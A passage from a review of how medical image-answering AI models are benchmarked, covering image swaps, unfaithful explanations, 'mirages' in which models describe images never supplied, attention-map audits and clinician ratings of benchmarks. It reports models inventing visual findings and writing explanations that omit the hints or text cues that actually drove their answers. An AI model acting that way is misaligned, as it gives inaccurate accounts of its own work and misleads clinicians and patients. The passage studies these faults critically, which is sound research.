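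The jump in accuracy without an image may overstate the harm. The original model did nine points worse with no image than with a blank one, perhaps because it sometimes declined to answer, and training may have made it guess more often. The advantage of a real image over a blank one barely changed, from 13.0 to 12.3 points. The advantage over a shuffled image rose from 12.8 to 16.5 points, but the confidence interval for that increase includes zero. Training made the model more accurate on these benchmarks but did not clearly make it rely more on the image.

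Even the gain in accuracy may have little to do with the look-alike images. Three of the four test benchmarks also supplied training material, and the largest improvement, 15 points, was on one of them, PMC-VQA. On VQA-RAD, which supplied none, accuracy rose by six points, a gain too small to rule out chance with 100 questions. The study compared CORAL with two other trained versions of the base model, but neither had the same training data. Training a second copy of the base model on the same questions without the half-point bonus would show what the bonus added.

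Zafar and colleagues also swapped in look-alike images when testing other models. Scores fell by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks and by 48 to 61 points on general ones. They still counted the original answer as correct, so a large fall suggests that a model uses the image, whereas Gu and colleagues marked answers against the new image. The smaller falls on medical benchmarks suggest that models rely less on medical images. However, the look-alikes were found with CLIP, which learned mainly from ordinary photographs and may be poor at finding medical images that call for a different answer.

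### Question format, labels and choice of models

Swaps are easy to score with yes/no questions, but a model can pass them by luck. When the new X-ray has the opposite label, a model that changes its answer for any reason gives the right one. The NEJM test has five options, so a model must also choose the right disease, and GPT-5's 51.7% is therefore not comparable with Gemma's OFR of 53.6%. The main clinical use of these systems for X-rays is drafting reports, which neither format resembles. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest applying the same swaps to generated reports.

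Wording can matter as much as format. When the researchers shortened the question to "Is [the finding] present? Yes or No.", Mistral and LLaVA-Med gave a usable answer to fewer than 2% of the questions about X-rays with marked regions. LLaVA-Med's few usable answers came from sentences that used "No." to mean "number". The researchers did not repeat the swaps with this wording, so the groupings apply to only one prompt.

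The labels came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and nobody checked all of them against the X-rays. A mistaken label can make a correct change of answer look like an error. Too few reports clearly ruled out pulmonary oedema, so Lotfinia and colleagues used X-rays with an uncertain label for it as negatives. Leaving out the 78 questions with uncertain labels changed the main measures by at most 2.8 points.

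Some systems had also been trained on part of the test material. MedGemma's training data included X-rays and reports from MIMIC-CXR, the source of the main question set, and RAD-DINO's classifiers had been trained on many of the replacement X-rays. RAD-DINO was no more accurate on the MIMIC-CXR questions whose X-rays were in its training data than on the others, so memorisation is a less likely reason for its lead.

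All the systems in the X-ray study were open-weight, and most were far smaller than the leading commercial models. The researchers left out closed models because they wanted fixed settings and access to the probabilities behind each answer. Image swaps require only the answers, so they can also be done with closed models. Gu and colleagues did this, but they used only 40 questions, made no same-disease comparison, and tested models released in 2025 or earlier.

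## Audits of the explanations models give

A doctor who asks a model about a patient normally has one X-ray and gets one answer. The doctor can't test the model by swapping in another image, but can check its explanation. If the explanation describes the image correctly and leads to the diagnosis, the doctor may naturally assume that the model reached the diagnosis that way.

That assumption conflates plausibility with faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if an expert finds it convincing, and faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer. In the invented question about the tall young man, a model might settle on a collapsed lung because of his age, build and symptoms, then write that the X-ray shows the edge of the lung away from the chest wall. The X-ray does show that, so a radiologist would approve of the explanation, but it isn't faithful because the model would have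 given the same answer without the X-ray.

### Step-by-step prompting

In their sixth stress test, Gu and colleagues told the models to think step by step and write out their reasoning before the answer, instead of giving only the chosen option. This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, lowered accuracy on VQA-RAD and the NEJM Image Challenge for every model except o4-mini, which gained two to five percentage points. The team also ran o3 on OmniMedVQA at reasoning effort levels from low to high. More effort brought only minor, inconsistent improvements.

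This is weak evidence against reasoning itself. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro already work through a question at length before they write a visible reply, so the new prompt mostly added a second, written account. Gu and colleagues suggest that o4-mini gained because smaller models benefit more from explicit structure, but one model's result isn't enough to confirm that. OmniMedVQA is also a poor test of whether longer reasoning helps, since the study's clinicians judged that its questions need little reasoning.

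The team then read the explanations and checked whether they were factually correct, matched the image and led to the final answer. Some correct answers came with explanations that cited findings absent from the image. Other explanations built on a misreading. For example, a model shown a normal chest X-ray might mistake a skin fold for the edge of a collapsed lung, then cite the patient's sudden pain as confirmation. Still others described the image region by region without getting closer to the answer.

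In one case illustrated in the 2025 preprint, the model had no image but still chose the right option and gave visual findings as its reason. An auditor can tell, without checking a picture, that the model made those findings up. When the model did have the image, the auditor's judgment of the explanation depends on their own reading of the image.

The preprint doesn't report how often each of these faults occurred, so the audit shows that they exist but not that they are common. They also don't count towards the study's robustness score, which averages only the first five tests. Jin and colleagues had already made the same basic observation in 2024, when they found flawed rationales behind correct answers from GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model.

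### Counting the errors

*Beyond Classification Accuracy* (2025), which introduced the neurology benchmark Neural-MedBench, gives counts, but only for wrong answers. Two board-certified neurologists each classified the main error in 100 randomly chosen incorrect responses and settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Main error | Meaning | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning failure | The model noted the right features but drew the wrong conclusion | 51% |
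| Perceptual failure | The model missed or misread something in the image | 27% |
| Visual hallucination | The model reported a finding that was not there | 13% |
| Knowledge gap | The model lacked a medical fact it needed | 9% |

The neurologists largely agreed even before they discussed the cases, with a kappa of 0.82 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The paper concludes that inference limits these models more than visual recognition does. But perceptual failures and hallucinations, which both concern the image, together make up 40% of the errors. With this sample size, the gap between 51% and 40% has a standard error of about 9.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

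The classification also assumes that the explanations accurately describe how the model reached its answers. Suppose a model predicts a brain tumour from the patient's symptoms and mentions swelling around it because tumours often cause swelling. If the scan happens to show swelling, the neurologists will conclude that the model observed it, and may then record a later mistake as a reasoning failure. The 51% may therefore include cases in which the model did not read the scan at all.

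Studies that examine only wrong answers leave out the explanations models give for correct ones. The clinicians who logged errors for *ClinEdge* (2026), a benchmark of real patient cases, noted that reasoning varied widely even among answers graded correct.

### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

Auditors can disagree about whether an X-ray shows a faint shadow. Asadi and colleagues avoided this problem by supplying no image, so any description of one was false. They distinguish the resulting mirages from ordinary hallucinations, in which a model adds a false detail to something real, as when it invents a reference in an essay. In a mirage, the model treats a missing image as present and bases the rest of its reply on that image.

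To measure how often this happens, they wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories. The categories include several kinds of medical image as well as birds, paintings, circuit diagrams and handwriting. The team sent only the text of each question, with no other instructions and no warning that the image was missing. On average, the models they tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, gave confident visual descriptions more than 60% of the time.

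The table lists some of the replies to medical questions.

| Subject of the question | Model | What the model reported |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal findings on a chest X-ray | GPT-5 | Clear lungs and a heart of normal size |
| Signs of diabetic eye disease in a photograph of the retina | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Small haemorrhages and yellowish deposits near the centre of the retina |
| Signs of a recent stroke on a brain scan | Gemini 3 Pro | A large stroke in the left half of the brain |
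| Type of tissue on a microscope slide | GPT-5 | Kidney |
| The same question about tissue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Heart muscle |

GPT-5 and Claude named different tissues when asked the same question, and each gave supporting detail. The wording of a question may influence what a model invents. Models reported the named disease in reply to both questions that mentioned one, but gave a normal report in reply to the open question about a chest X-ray. These are only a few selected examples.

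The 60% figure depends on an automated judge, GPT-5, which flagged replies that mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies it did not flag. This differs somewhat from the share that describe an imaginary image, because it includes bare answers with no visual detail and excludes even long descriptions of an imaginary scan if the model hedges. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested. Having people check a sample of its verdicts would make the size of any error clearer.

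Sample size is less of a problem for the average than for individual categories. At a true rate of 60%, the standard error is about 3.5 points for 200 questions but 15 points for the ten questions in one category. Phantom-0 is therefore too small to show, for instance, that a model invents brain scans more often than chest X-rays.

### Prompts that make mirages more likely

Asadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with an instruction, of a kind common in benchmark tests, for the model to base its statements "on the visual evidence in the data". There was no such evidence, but most models now produced mirages for 90% to 100% of the questions.

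Mentioning an attachment had a similar effect. The models flagged missing images more often in their chat interfaces than through the APIs that other software uses, which suggests that the chat products have extra safeguards. When the researchers added a line saying that the message had one attachment, mirages became about as frequent in the chat interfaces as through the APIs.

Software can produce this false line by accident, so a model's response to it matters even if relying on the line is arguably excusable. A hospital program might fill in a standard prompt that announces one image when that image has failed to upload. If the model describes a scan anyway, the user gets no sign that anything went wrong.

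The researchers also used the attachment line in a separate experiment, which tested how Gemini 3 Pro responds when it receives no image. They asked it to describe an image and give a final diagnosis for a skin mole, an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), a brain MRI scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology image. They sent each of the five requests 200 times, changing only the random seed, the number that controls which of several likely words the model picks. The spread of the 200 diagnoses for each request shows which ones the model tends to give by default.

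The most frequent results included "normal" and a combined category for refusals, empty replies and replies that noted the missing image. But diseases, taken together, were considerably more common in all five fields. They included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment. A patient whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could therefore be diagnosed with skin cancer.

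Asadi and colleagues describe this as a bias towards disease. Asking for a "final diagnosis" may explain part of it, because the phrase implies that there is something to diagnose. Published images are probably another source, since textbooks and case reports mostly show disease. The 200 repeats measure the model's tendencies precisely, but only for one wording per field, and the experiment covered only one model. GPT-5's normal chest X-ray report shows that mirages can also err towards normal findings. For a patient with a collapsed lung, a false report of clear lungs would be at least as dangerous as a false alarm.

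The distribution of invented diagnoses can serve as a baseline. If a model's diagnoses are distributed in much the same way with and without real X-rays, the X-rays are probably adding little. Asadi and colleagues report that a companion study of heart images built such comparisons into a larger system, in which a coordinating program compared each model's replies with those it gave to reworded questions and to questions without the image. The system's mirage rate fell to zero with no loss of diagnostic accuracy, although the individual models still produced mirages when used alone.

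### What an explanation can prove about an answer

A model can have a high mirage rate and still use the images it receives, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Gemini 3 Pro invented many diagnoses, yet having the images roughly doubled its accuracy on MedXpertQA-MM.

The same caution applies when the image is present and the explanation is wrong. A model could correctly detect the edge of a collapsed lung and then add that the windpipe has shifted, because reports often mention the two together. Part of its explanation would be false, but its diagnosis would still depend on the X-ray. Reasoning models such as o3 also do much of their work in hidden text before they reply, so they may write the visible explanation separately.

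A good explanation also does not prove that a model used the image. The text-only model that Asadi and colleagues trained on ReXVQA had never processed an X-ray, but it wrote explanations as well as answers, and they describe some of these explanations as indistinguishable from the benchmark's own. When the larger models answered benchmark questions without images, they often described an image that would justify their answer and left out the textual cues that could have led them to it.

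A model can give the same explanation whether or not it used the image, so researchers have to test explanations by changing the written reasoning or the prompt and comparing the results. One method is to remove or alter steps in the reasoning and ask for the answer again. If the answer stays the same, those steps were probably not needed. Another method is to add a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option but its explanation never mentions the hint, the explanation has left out a cause of the answer.

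The Prompt Index's *Faith vs. Plausibility in Medical LLM Reasoning* summarises a study that used both methods on three commercial models. Altering the reasoning often did not change the answer, although this does not prove that the reasoning was unfaithful, because a model may be able to work out a deleted step again. The models also followed hints, including wrong ones, without clearly acknowledging them. The order of the options had comparatively little influence. Physicians and laypeople also rated the explanations, and their trust did not always match how faithful the explanations were.

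For image questions, an audit could use the image swap. Researchers could ask a model the same question about two X-rays, one showing a collapsed lung and one normal, and then ask radiologists to match each explanation to its X-ray. If the radiologists were right only half the time, the explanations would contain nothing specific to the images. If they did much better, information from the image must have reached the explanation, although it might not have determined the answer.

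Invented findings are harmful even when the diagnosis is right and depends on the image, because doctors act on findings as well as diagnoses. A report of a shifted windpipe suggests that air is building up under pressure in the chest, which is an emergency, while a small lung collapse without that sign may need only observation.

### Attention maps and radiologists' marks

Some audits examine the model's internal calculations instead of its words. When a multimodal model produces an answer, it gives each patch of the image an attention weight that controls how much information the patch passes on. Researchers can combine these weights into a heat map and lay it over the X-ray. A bright area over the diseased part of a lung seems to show that the model used the right part of the image.

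A 2026 audit from the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad compared AI models' heat maps with marks that radiologists had drawn on chest X-rays. The Russian technology site iXBT described the results in *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heat maps"). The audit tested four models on three public datasets and a group of patients with collapsed lungs. MAIRA-2, a model built to write radiology reports, matched the marks best, followed by MedGemma-4B and then two versions of LLaVA, one of them medical.

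The audit also compared the maps with simple anatomical templates, which show where a finding appears on average. Suppose radiologists mark fluid at the base of the lung on 90 of 100 X-rays and elsewhere on the other ten. A template that always highlights the base will match those 90 without using the images. A model whose maps match the same 90 may be using the details of each X-ray, or it may have learned where fluid usually collects. The other ten X-rays can distinguish these explanations, because the template fails on all of them.

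On typical cases, none of the models located the disease more accurately than the templates did. On atypical cases, the maps from MAIRA-2 and MedGemma followed the individual image. Both models can therefore find disease in unexpected places, but averaging over mostly typical cases would reward them and the two LLaVA models for accuracy that a fixed template could match.

Radiologists also rated the maps for 124 cases, and their judgements differed from the automatic scores. A broad highlighted area that made clinical sense could convince them more than one that closely matched the marked region. Their approval therefore measures how plausible a map looks, as it does for written explanations.

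Even an accurate heat map shows only which patches of the image the model attended to, and those patches may have had little effect on the answer. Covering part of the image, as Lotfinia and colleagues did, tests that effect directly. LLaVA-Med answered Yes to every question in their swap test, so even if a heat map had highlighted the right region, that region could not have been the reason for the answers.

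## Clinicians' ratings of what each benchmark demands

GPT-5 scored similarly on the NEJM and JAMA quizzes, but removing the images lowered its accuracy much more on the NEJM quiz. The quizzes evidently make different demands, which a leaderboard doesn't show. Gu and colleagues therefore had clinicians use a rubric to rate what each benchmark demands.

### Ten dimensions, each scored from 1 to 3

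The rubric in the 2025 preprint has five dimensions for reasoning, listed first in the table, and five for the image. The last column scores the invented question about the tall young man with a collapsed lung on each dimension. These scores are only an illustration, and another doctor might score the question differently.

| Dimension | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Collapsed-lung question |
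|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning steps | One step, such as naming an organ | Combining findings | Weighing several diagnoses or reasoning in stages | 3 |
| Clinical context | None | Some, such as a complaint | Full scenario with history and laboratory results | 2 |
| Time or sequence | Doesn't matter | Sometimes matters | Always matters or is essential | 1 |
| Uncertainty | None | Sometimes vague | Requires hedging between possibilities | 1 |
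| Effect on decisions | None, as in trivia | Some, such as triage | High, such as choosing a treatment | 3 |
| Answerable from text alone | Yes | Maybe | No, the image is essential | 2 |
| Visual detail | A glance is enough | Moderate reading | Expert-level detail, such as a faint boundary | 3 |
| Location in the image | Doesn't matter | Side or region matters | Exact location is critical | 2 |
| Sensitivity to image quality | None | Some | Subtle differences matter | 3 |
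| Comparing views or dates | Unnecessary | Sometimes useful | Critical | 1 |

The scores average 2.0 for reasoning and 2.2 for the image. The most debatable score is the 2 for text alone, since many doctors would suspect a collapsed lung from the history but still want the X-ray. The dermatomyositis question would get a 3 for text alone, because a doctor could infer almost nothing from its text.

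The reasoning axis partly reflects how much is at stake rather than how complex a question is. A collapsed lung gets the top score for its effect on decisions even if the reader spots it at once. A longer patient history raises the reasoning score, but it also lowers the visual score because it makes a question easier to answer without the image. JAMA's long case descriptions would therefore push it almost automatically towards high reasoning and low visual demand. The time and comparison axes also overlap. A question about whether pneumonia has improved since last week's X-ray would score high on both for the same reason.

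### Where the benchmarks fall

Three board-certified clinicians independently scored each benchmark on each dimension, and Gu and colleagues took the median of the three scores. They then placed the benchmarks on a map with one axis for reasoning and one for visual complexity, but they don't give a formula for combining the five scores on each axis.

| | Simple reasoning | Complex reasoning |
|---|---|---|
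| **High visual demand** | VQA-RAD, PMC-VQA, MIMIC-CXR | NEJM Image Challenge |
| **Low visual demand** | OmniMedVQA | JAMA Clinical Challenge |

The clinicians rated whole benchmarks, so each benchmark has a single position even if its questions vary widely. OmniMedVQA draws on dozens of datasets, and VQA-RAD is much smaller but also mixed. Of the 430 yes/no questions that Asadi and colleagues took from VQA-RAD, 201 ask whether something is present, 46 ask about size and 32 ask about the type of scan. A doctor can recognise a CT scan at a glance, but has to compare widths to judge whether a heart is enlarged.

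If half of a benchmark's questions require the image and the other half don't, a clinician might reasonably give an overall score of "maybe", which describes none of the questions. The median can also hide disagreement, since scores of 1, 1 and 3 have the same median as three scores of 1.

### How far the clinicians agreed

Gu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for three or more raters that corrects for chance:

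κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement, the share of rater pairs that gave the same score, averaged over the benchmarks. *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if the raters had drawn their scores at random from the overall mix. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose three clinicians score six benchmarks on one dimension.

| Benchmark | Clinician 1 | Clinician 2 | Clinician 3 | Share of pairs that agree |
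|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| F | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |

The average of the last column is 0.778. Each score makes up a third of the 18 ratings, so the agreement expected by chance is (1/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)², or 0.333. Kappa is therefore (0.778 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333), which is 0.67. If the third clinician had given benchmark E a 1, kappa would have been 0.83. With so few benchmarks, a single rating can change kappa by 0.16.

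The kappas in the preprint range from 0.67 for visual detail to 0.90 for whether the text alone is enough, with 0.86 for clinical context. Gu and colleagues call this moderate to strong agreement. But they give the number of benchmarks as six in one place and nine in another, and 0.90 is too high for either number. With three raters, three possible scores and *N* benchmarks, kappa can be at most 1 − 1/*N* unless agreement is perfect. That limit is 0.83 for six benchmarks and 0.89 for nine.

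The clinicians may have rated more benchmarks than the preprint mentions, or scored samples of questions separately. The team may also have used a version of kappa that gives partial credit for close ratings, whereas the standard version treats a 1 and a 3 as the same amount of disagreement as a 1 and a 2. Publishing the individual ratings would show which, if any, of these explanations is right.

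Even perfect agreement would not make the ratings correct, because doctors with similar training may share a mistaken belief about which questions need an image. The clinicians agreed most about whether questions can be answered from the text alone, which is also what researchers can check most directly, by removing the images.

### Ratings compared with model behaviour

The ratings fit the image-removal results for the two journal quizzes, but this is only modest support for the map. Gu and colleagues chose the dimensions to capture demands that their stress tests had revealed. They also removed the images from only these two benchmarks, so a random guess about which quiz depended more on its images would have been right half the time.

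The clinicians' rating fits VQA-RAD less well. They placed it among the visual benchmarks, but Asadi and colleagues found that models keep much of their score on it without the images. This is partly because the yes/no format inflates text-only scores. On open-ended questions, where lucky guesses are rarer, *RadImageNet-VQA* reports text-only accuracies of 11.5% to 33% on VQA-RAD and SLAKE. The clinicians' rating may therefore suit the open-ended questions better than the yes/no ones.

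A model's training also affects how much it needs the image. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 100 questions from each of several benchmarks. One was the original model, and the other two were trained further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Of those two, one was trained on medical questions without images and the other on PMC-VQA questions with their images. The table gives accuracies (%) with the real image, a plain grey image and a random image from the same benchmark.

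| Benchmark | Version of the model | Real image | Grey image | Random image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-VQA | Original | 50 | 29 | 25 |
| PMC-VQA | Trained on text questions | 44 | 30 | 25 |
| PMC-VQA | Trained on PMC-VQA | 57 | 48 | 44 |
| VQA-RAD | Original | 54 | 44 | 45 |
| VQA-RAD | Trained on text questions | 63 | 51 | 49 |
| VQA-RAD | Trained on PMC-VQA | 63 | 44 | 46 |

The original model lost 21 points on PMC-VQA when a grey image replaced the real one, but only 10 on VQA-RAD, although the clinicians had placed both benchmarks in the same group. Each benchmark was tested with 100 questions, so that difference could be due to chance.

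Training on PMC-VQA had a clearer effect. It raised accuracy on that benchmark by seven points with the real images and by 19 with the grey ones. Training on text questions raised accuracy with the grey images by only one point, so general medical knowledge is an unlikely explanation for the 19-point gain. The model had probably learned patterns in the wording of PMC-VQA's questions and answers. Clinicians would rate the test questions the same before and after training, because the questions did not change, but the trained model could answer many more of them without the picture.

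The clinicians' ratings and the removal tests therefore measure different things. Under the rubric, a doctor answers "Could you answer correctly without looking at the image?" for a human reader who has not studied thousands of similar questions. A removal test shows what one particular model can do with the text. Doctors may need the image for a benchmark that a model can answer without it. The rating is then right about people but a poor guide to what the model's score means.

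Asadi and colleagues go further and argue that inspecting a benchmark's questions cannot reveal all the ones that models can answer without images. GPT-5's results on the 175 NEJM questions that clinicians selected as needing the image support a weaker conclusion. Without the images, GPT-5 did much worse on these questions than on the full set, though still better than chance. Its accuracy with the images was also lower on them, so they may have been harder in general. Even so, the clinicians seem to have removed many, but not all, of the questions that GPT-5 could answer from text.

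### Testing a benchmark against hospital records

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with tests of intelligence and depression, which measure things that nobody can observe directly. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, propose borrowing their methods. They distinguish three traditional kinds of evidence:

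- Content validity concerns whether a test covers its subject. For example, a 1982 review found that a widely used depression questionnaire fully covered six of the nine diagnostic criteria then in use.
- Criterion validity concerns whether scores predict an outside result, such as a psychiatrist's diagnosis.
- Construct validity, in its original narrow sense, concerns whether differences in scores reflect differences in the ability or condition itself.

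In modern theory, all three count as evidence of construct validity in the broad sense. The clinicians' ratings are evidence about the benchmarks' content, and removing the images gives evidence about whether scores reflect the ability to read them. Neither shows whether a high score predicts good performance with patients.

Alaa and colleagues tested that for MedQA, a set of written examination questions. They used questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis. For each one, they searched the records of a large academic medical centre for ten doctors' notes that had the same drug or diagnosis in the assessment and plan, then tested models on those cases. Their main measure, α, is a model's accuracy on the cases matched to questions it had answered correctly. The last column of the table is approximate because it is calculated from rounded published figures.

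| Model | MedQA (%) | All patient cases (%) | Cases matched to correct MedQA answers, α (%) | Cases matched to wrong MedQA answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 54 | 48 | 56 | 39 |
| GPT-4 | 71 | 28 | 29 | 26 |
| Chimera Llama | 60 | 45 | 48 | 41 |
| Biomerge | 57 | 36 | 49 | 19 |
| Orpomed | 49 | 24 | 38 | 11 |
| JSL MedLlama | 61 | 37 | 49 | 18 |
| PMY MedLlama | 75 | 36 | 45 | 9 |

Alaa and colleagues note that α is only slightly higher than accuracy on all cases, and conclude that a correct MedQA answer does not strongly predict success with similar patients. But accuracy on all cases includes the cases used to calculate α, which makes the difference look small. Comparing the last two columns shows a stronger link. PMY MedLlama was right on about 45% of cases when it had answered the matching question correctly and about 9% when it had not. For five of the seven models, the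 difference between these two figures is at least 17 percentage points.

MedQA did much worse at ranking the models. Alaa and colleagues describe a "modest correlation" between accuracy on the benchmark and on patient cases, but across these seven models the correlation is −0.06. This is partly because GPT-4 often failed to answer when given real notes, but excluding GPT-4 raises the correlation to only 0.18. On these figures, MedQA gives some indication of which topics a model can handle but is almost no help in choosing between models.

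The MedQA questions and the hospital cases differ in more than the patient. Only MedQA offers answer options, and accuracy on it falls as the number of options rises. The hospital notes also contain many more medical concepts than the questions do, often irrelevant ones. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that matching cases by the correct answer may be a poor measure of clinical similarity. They present the experiment, which did not involve images, as a proof of concept. Researchers could run a similar test on an image benchmark by matching its questions to scans from a hospital's archive.

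*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) is more favourable to MedQA. Its method, MedCheck, scores medical benchmarks against a list of quality criteria. To validate it, the researchers compared three models' results on three benchmarks with the same models' results on 100 JAMA Clinical Challenge cases. The correlation was 0.995 for BRIDGE, 0.946 for MedQA and 0.932 for COGNET-MD. BRIDGE also had the highest MedCheck score of the three, and COGNET-MD had the lowest.

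Three models are far too few to draw conclusions from these correlations. A correlation of 0.946 from three points has a p-value of about 0.21, and even 0.995 gives about 0.06. The order of the three correlations matches the order of the MedCheck scores, but that would happen by chance one time in six. JAMA is also a published quiz, so agreement with it doesn't show that a benchmark predicts performance on hospital records. These results don't contradict those of Alaa and colleagues, who used a different outcome and more models.

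Alaa and colleagues also discuss critics who doubt that any fixed benchmark is adequate. These critics object that medicine changes while a benchmark stays the same, that evaluation should measure the effect on doctors' decisions, and that simulated conversations would be better tests. Alaa and colleagues reply that simulations are also constructed tests that need validation, and that few researchers can place a model in a working hospital. This lack of access explains why benchmarks are popular, but it doesn't make them better evidence about patients.

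Concern about validity extends well beyond medicine. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading AI conferences, calls for better reporting on what benchmarks measure and offers a checklist for their developers.

### MedHELM's map of medical work

A benchmark can also be described by the job it represents. In *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026) began by listing 98 tasks that people in healthcare perform. They sorted these into five categories and 21 subcategories. The categories were clinical decision support, clinical notes, patient communication, medical research, and administration. They then surveyed 29 clinicians from 14 specialties at four institutions.

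The clinicians assigned 96.7% of the subcategories to the intended category and rated the list's coverage of routine medical work at 4.21 out of 5. They also left 107 comments, which helped the team expand the list to 121 tasks in 22 subcategories.

The sorting result is less impressive than it looks because some names make the category obvious. "Managing research enrollment," for example, clearly belongs under medical research assistance. The exercise shows that clinicians understood the categories, but they were not asked whether a given benchmark measures the task it stands for. The coverage rating is more informative because clinicians could object if the list left out their daily work.

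MedHELM's 37 benchmarks cover all 22 subcategories, but 15 subcategories have only one benchmark each. A shortcut in one of those benchmarks will affect the score for its whole subcategory. Twelve benchmarks were new and drew on patient records, which addresses one of the main complaints about examination questions. Alaa and colleagues caution that building a benchmark from real records still involves design choices that need checking.

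The two schemes would describe the same benchmark differently. MedHELM classes interpreting an X-ray as diagnostic support, whether the finding is obvious or barely visible. Gu and colleagues' rubric separates those cases, but it would not distinguish a discharge summary from a letter to an insurer if both required similar reasoning. Someone choosing a model for a hospital would need to know both what the task is and how demanding it is.

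MedHELM also shows that scores reported by category, as Gu and colleagues recommend, can be hard to compare across categories. The models scored 0.76 to 0.89 on patient communication and only 0.53 to 0.63 on administration. Five of the eight communication benchmarks use grades from a panel of AI models, whereas all five administration benchmarks use automatic matching against a key or a set of codes. Some of the gap may come from stricter marking of the administration benchmarks. Comparing models within one category avoids this problem.

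### Ratings as benchmark metadata

Gu and colleagues propose that every benchmark come with metadata on its reasoning and visual complexity, based on a rubric like theirs. They also want users to choose benchmarks that match the intended use. A hospital that wanted a model to read scans would then know not to rely on a high JAMA score, which is weak evidence of that ability.

The same label could mislead on other benchmarks. A hospital that saw "high visual demand" beside VQA-RAD might take a high score as proof that a model reads X-rays well. The metadata should therefore also give the accuracy expected from guessing and the accuracy of several named models without the images, with the date of each test. Developers would have to update these figures because each new model may have learned more of the benchmark's patterns.

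Rating each question would be more useful than giving the whole benchmark one rating, but it takes much more work. Three clinicians would have to make 60,000 judgements to score all 2,000 questions in MedXpertQA-MM on ten dimensions. Scoring a random sample of 100 questions would take only 3,000 judgements and would estimate the share that require the image with a standard error of at most five percentage points.

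AI models could also do the rating. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced a method that scores individual questions on 18 kinds of demand and separately measures how hard the answer is to guess. According to *Scales++* (2025), GPT-4o gives each question a score from 0 to 5 on each scale. *General Scales* also examines whether people's ratings agree with the AI model's and whether the ratings help to predict performance. Gu and colleagues report agreement between clinicians but have not tested whether the clinicians' ratings help to predict performance.

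Asadi and colleagues use models' answers instead of ratings to decide which questions to keep. Their filter, B-Clean, removes every question that at least one of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, it left 514 of the 2,000 questions in MedXpertQA-MM. Many of the removals are due to luck, since three models guessing independently among five options would eliminate about 49% of the questions even if the text contained no clues. Running each question several times with the options in different orders would help separate lucky guesses from questions that a model can reliably answer from the text.

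Researchers could test clinicians' ratings more fairly than the comparison with NEJM and JAMA does. Clinicians would rate a sample of questions from several new benchmarks before anyone had run a model on them, and researchers would then measure how much accuracy many models lost when the images were removed. If the losses were much larger on questions rated as needing the image than on the others, the ratings would be worth publishing with every benchmark. If the losses were similar, measured text-only accuracy would be the better label.

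## Comparisons of model scores across benchmarks

Gu and colleagues argue that medical benchmarks test different things, and that treating them as interchangeable hides models' failures. "Interchangeable" could mean that two benchmarks measure the same ability, or only that they rank models in the same order, so that either would do for choosing a model. Benchmarks that measure different abilities can still rank models in the same order.

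### Seven models on six benchmarks

The table combines scores from several tables in the 2025 preprint. The first five columns of scores are accuracies (%). The last column gives the inverse of RadCliQ for writing chest X-ray reports on MIMIC-CXR. RadCliQ combines several ways of comparing a model's report with the radiologist's. Higher is better in every column.

| Model | VQA-RAD | PMC-VQA | OmniMedVQA | JAMA | NEJM | Reports (1/RadCliQ) |
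|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.85 | 58.85 | 87.43 | 86.59 | 80.89 | 0.628 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.30 | 58.44 | 85.69 | 84.84 | 79.95 | 0.648 |
| OpenAI o3 | 65.63 | 60.08 | 85.49 | 84.75 | 80.89 | 0.596 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 64.08 | 59.47 | 81.43 | 80.46 | 75.91 | 0.626 |
| GPT-4o | 60.98 | 50.21 | 73.31 | 69.94 | 66.90 | 0.670 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 45.68 | 40.95 | 54.01 | 38.21 | 33.16 | 0.496 |
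| LLaVA-Med-1.5 | 44.35 | 6.17 | 68.66 | 22.74 | 29.04 | – |

The NEJM scores of the last two models cover all 947 collected questions, while the others cover the 743 that passed the content filters.

LLaVA-Med beat DeepSeek-VL2 by almost 15 points on OmniMedVQA but scored 6.17% on PMC-VQA, where guessing among four options would give about 25%. A score that low probably means that many of its replies weren't in the required format. *Medmarks* reports the same problem in text-only tests, where models sometimes chose the right option but lost the mark because of how they wrote it. Even GPT-5.1 occasionally wrote a paragraph when asked for a short answer. The *Medmarks* marking function accepts the letter, the exact text of the option or both.

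### How closely the rankings agree

The preprint doesn't report rank correlations, but they are easy to calculate from its tables for the five strongest models. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 when two benchmarks give the same order and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other.

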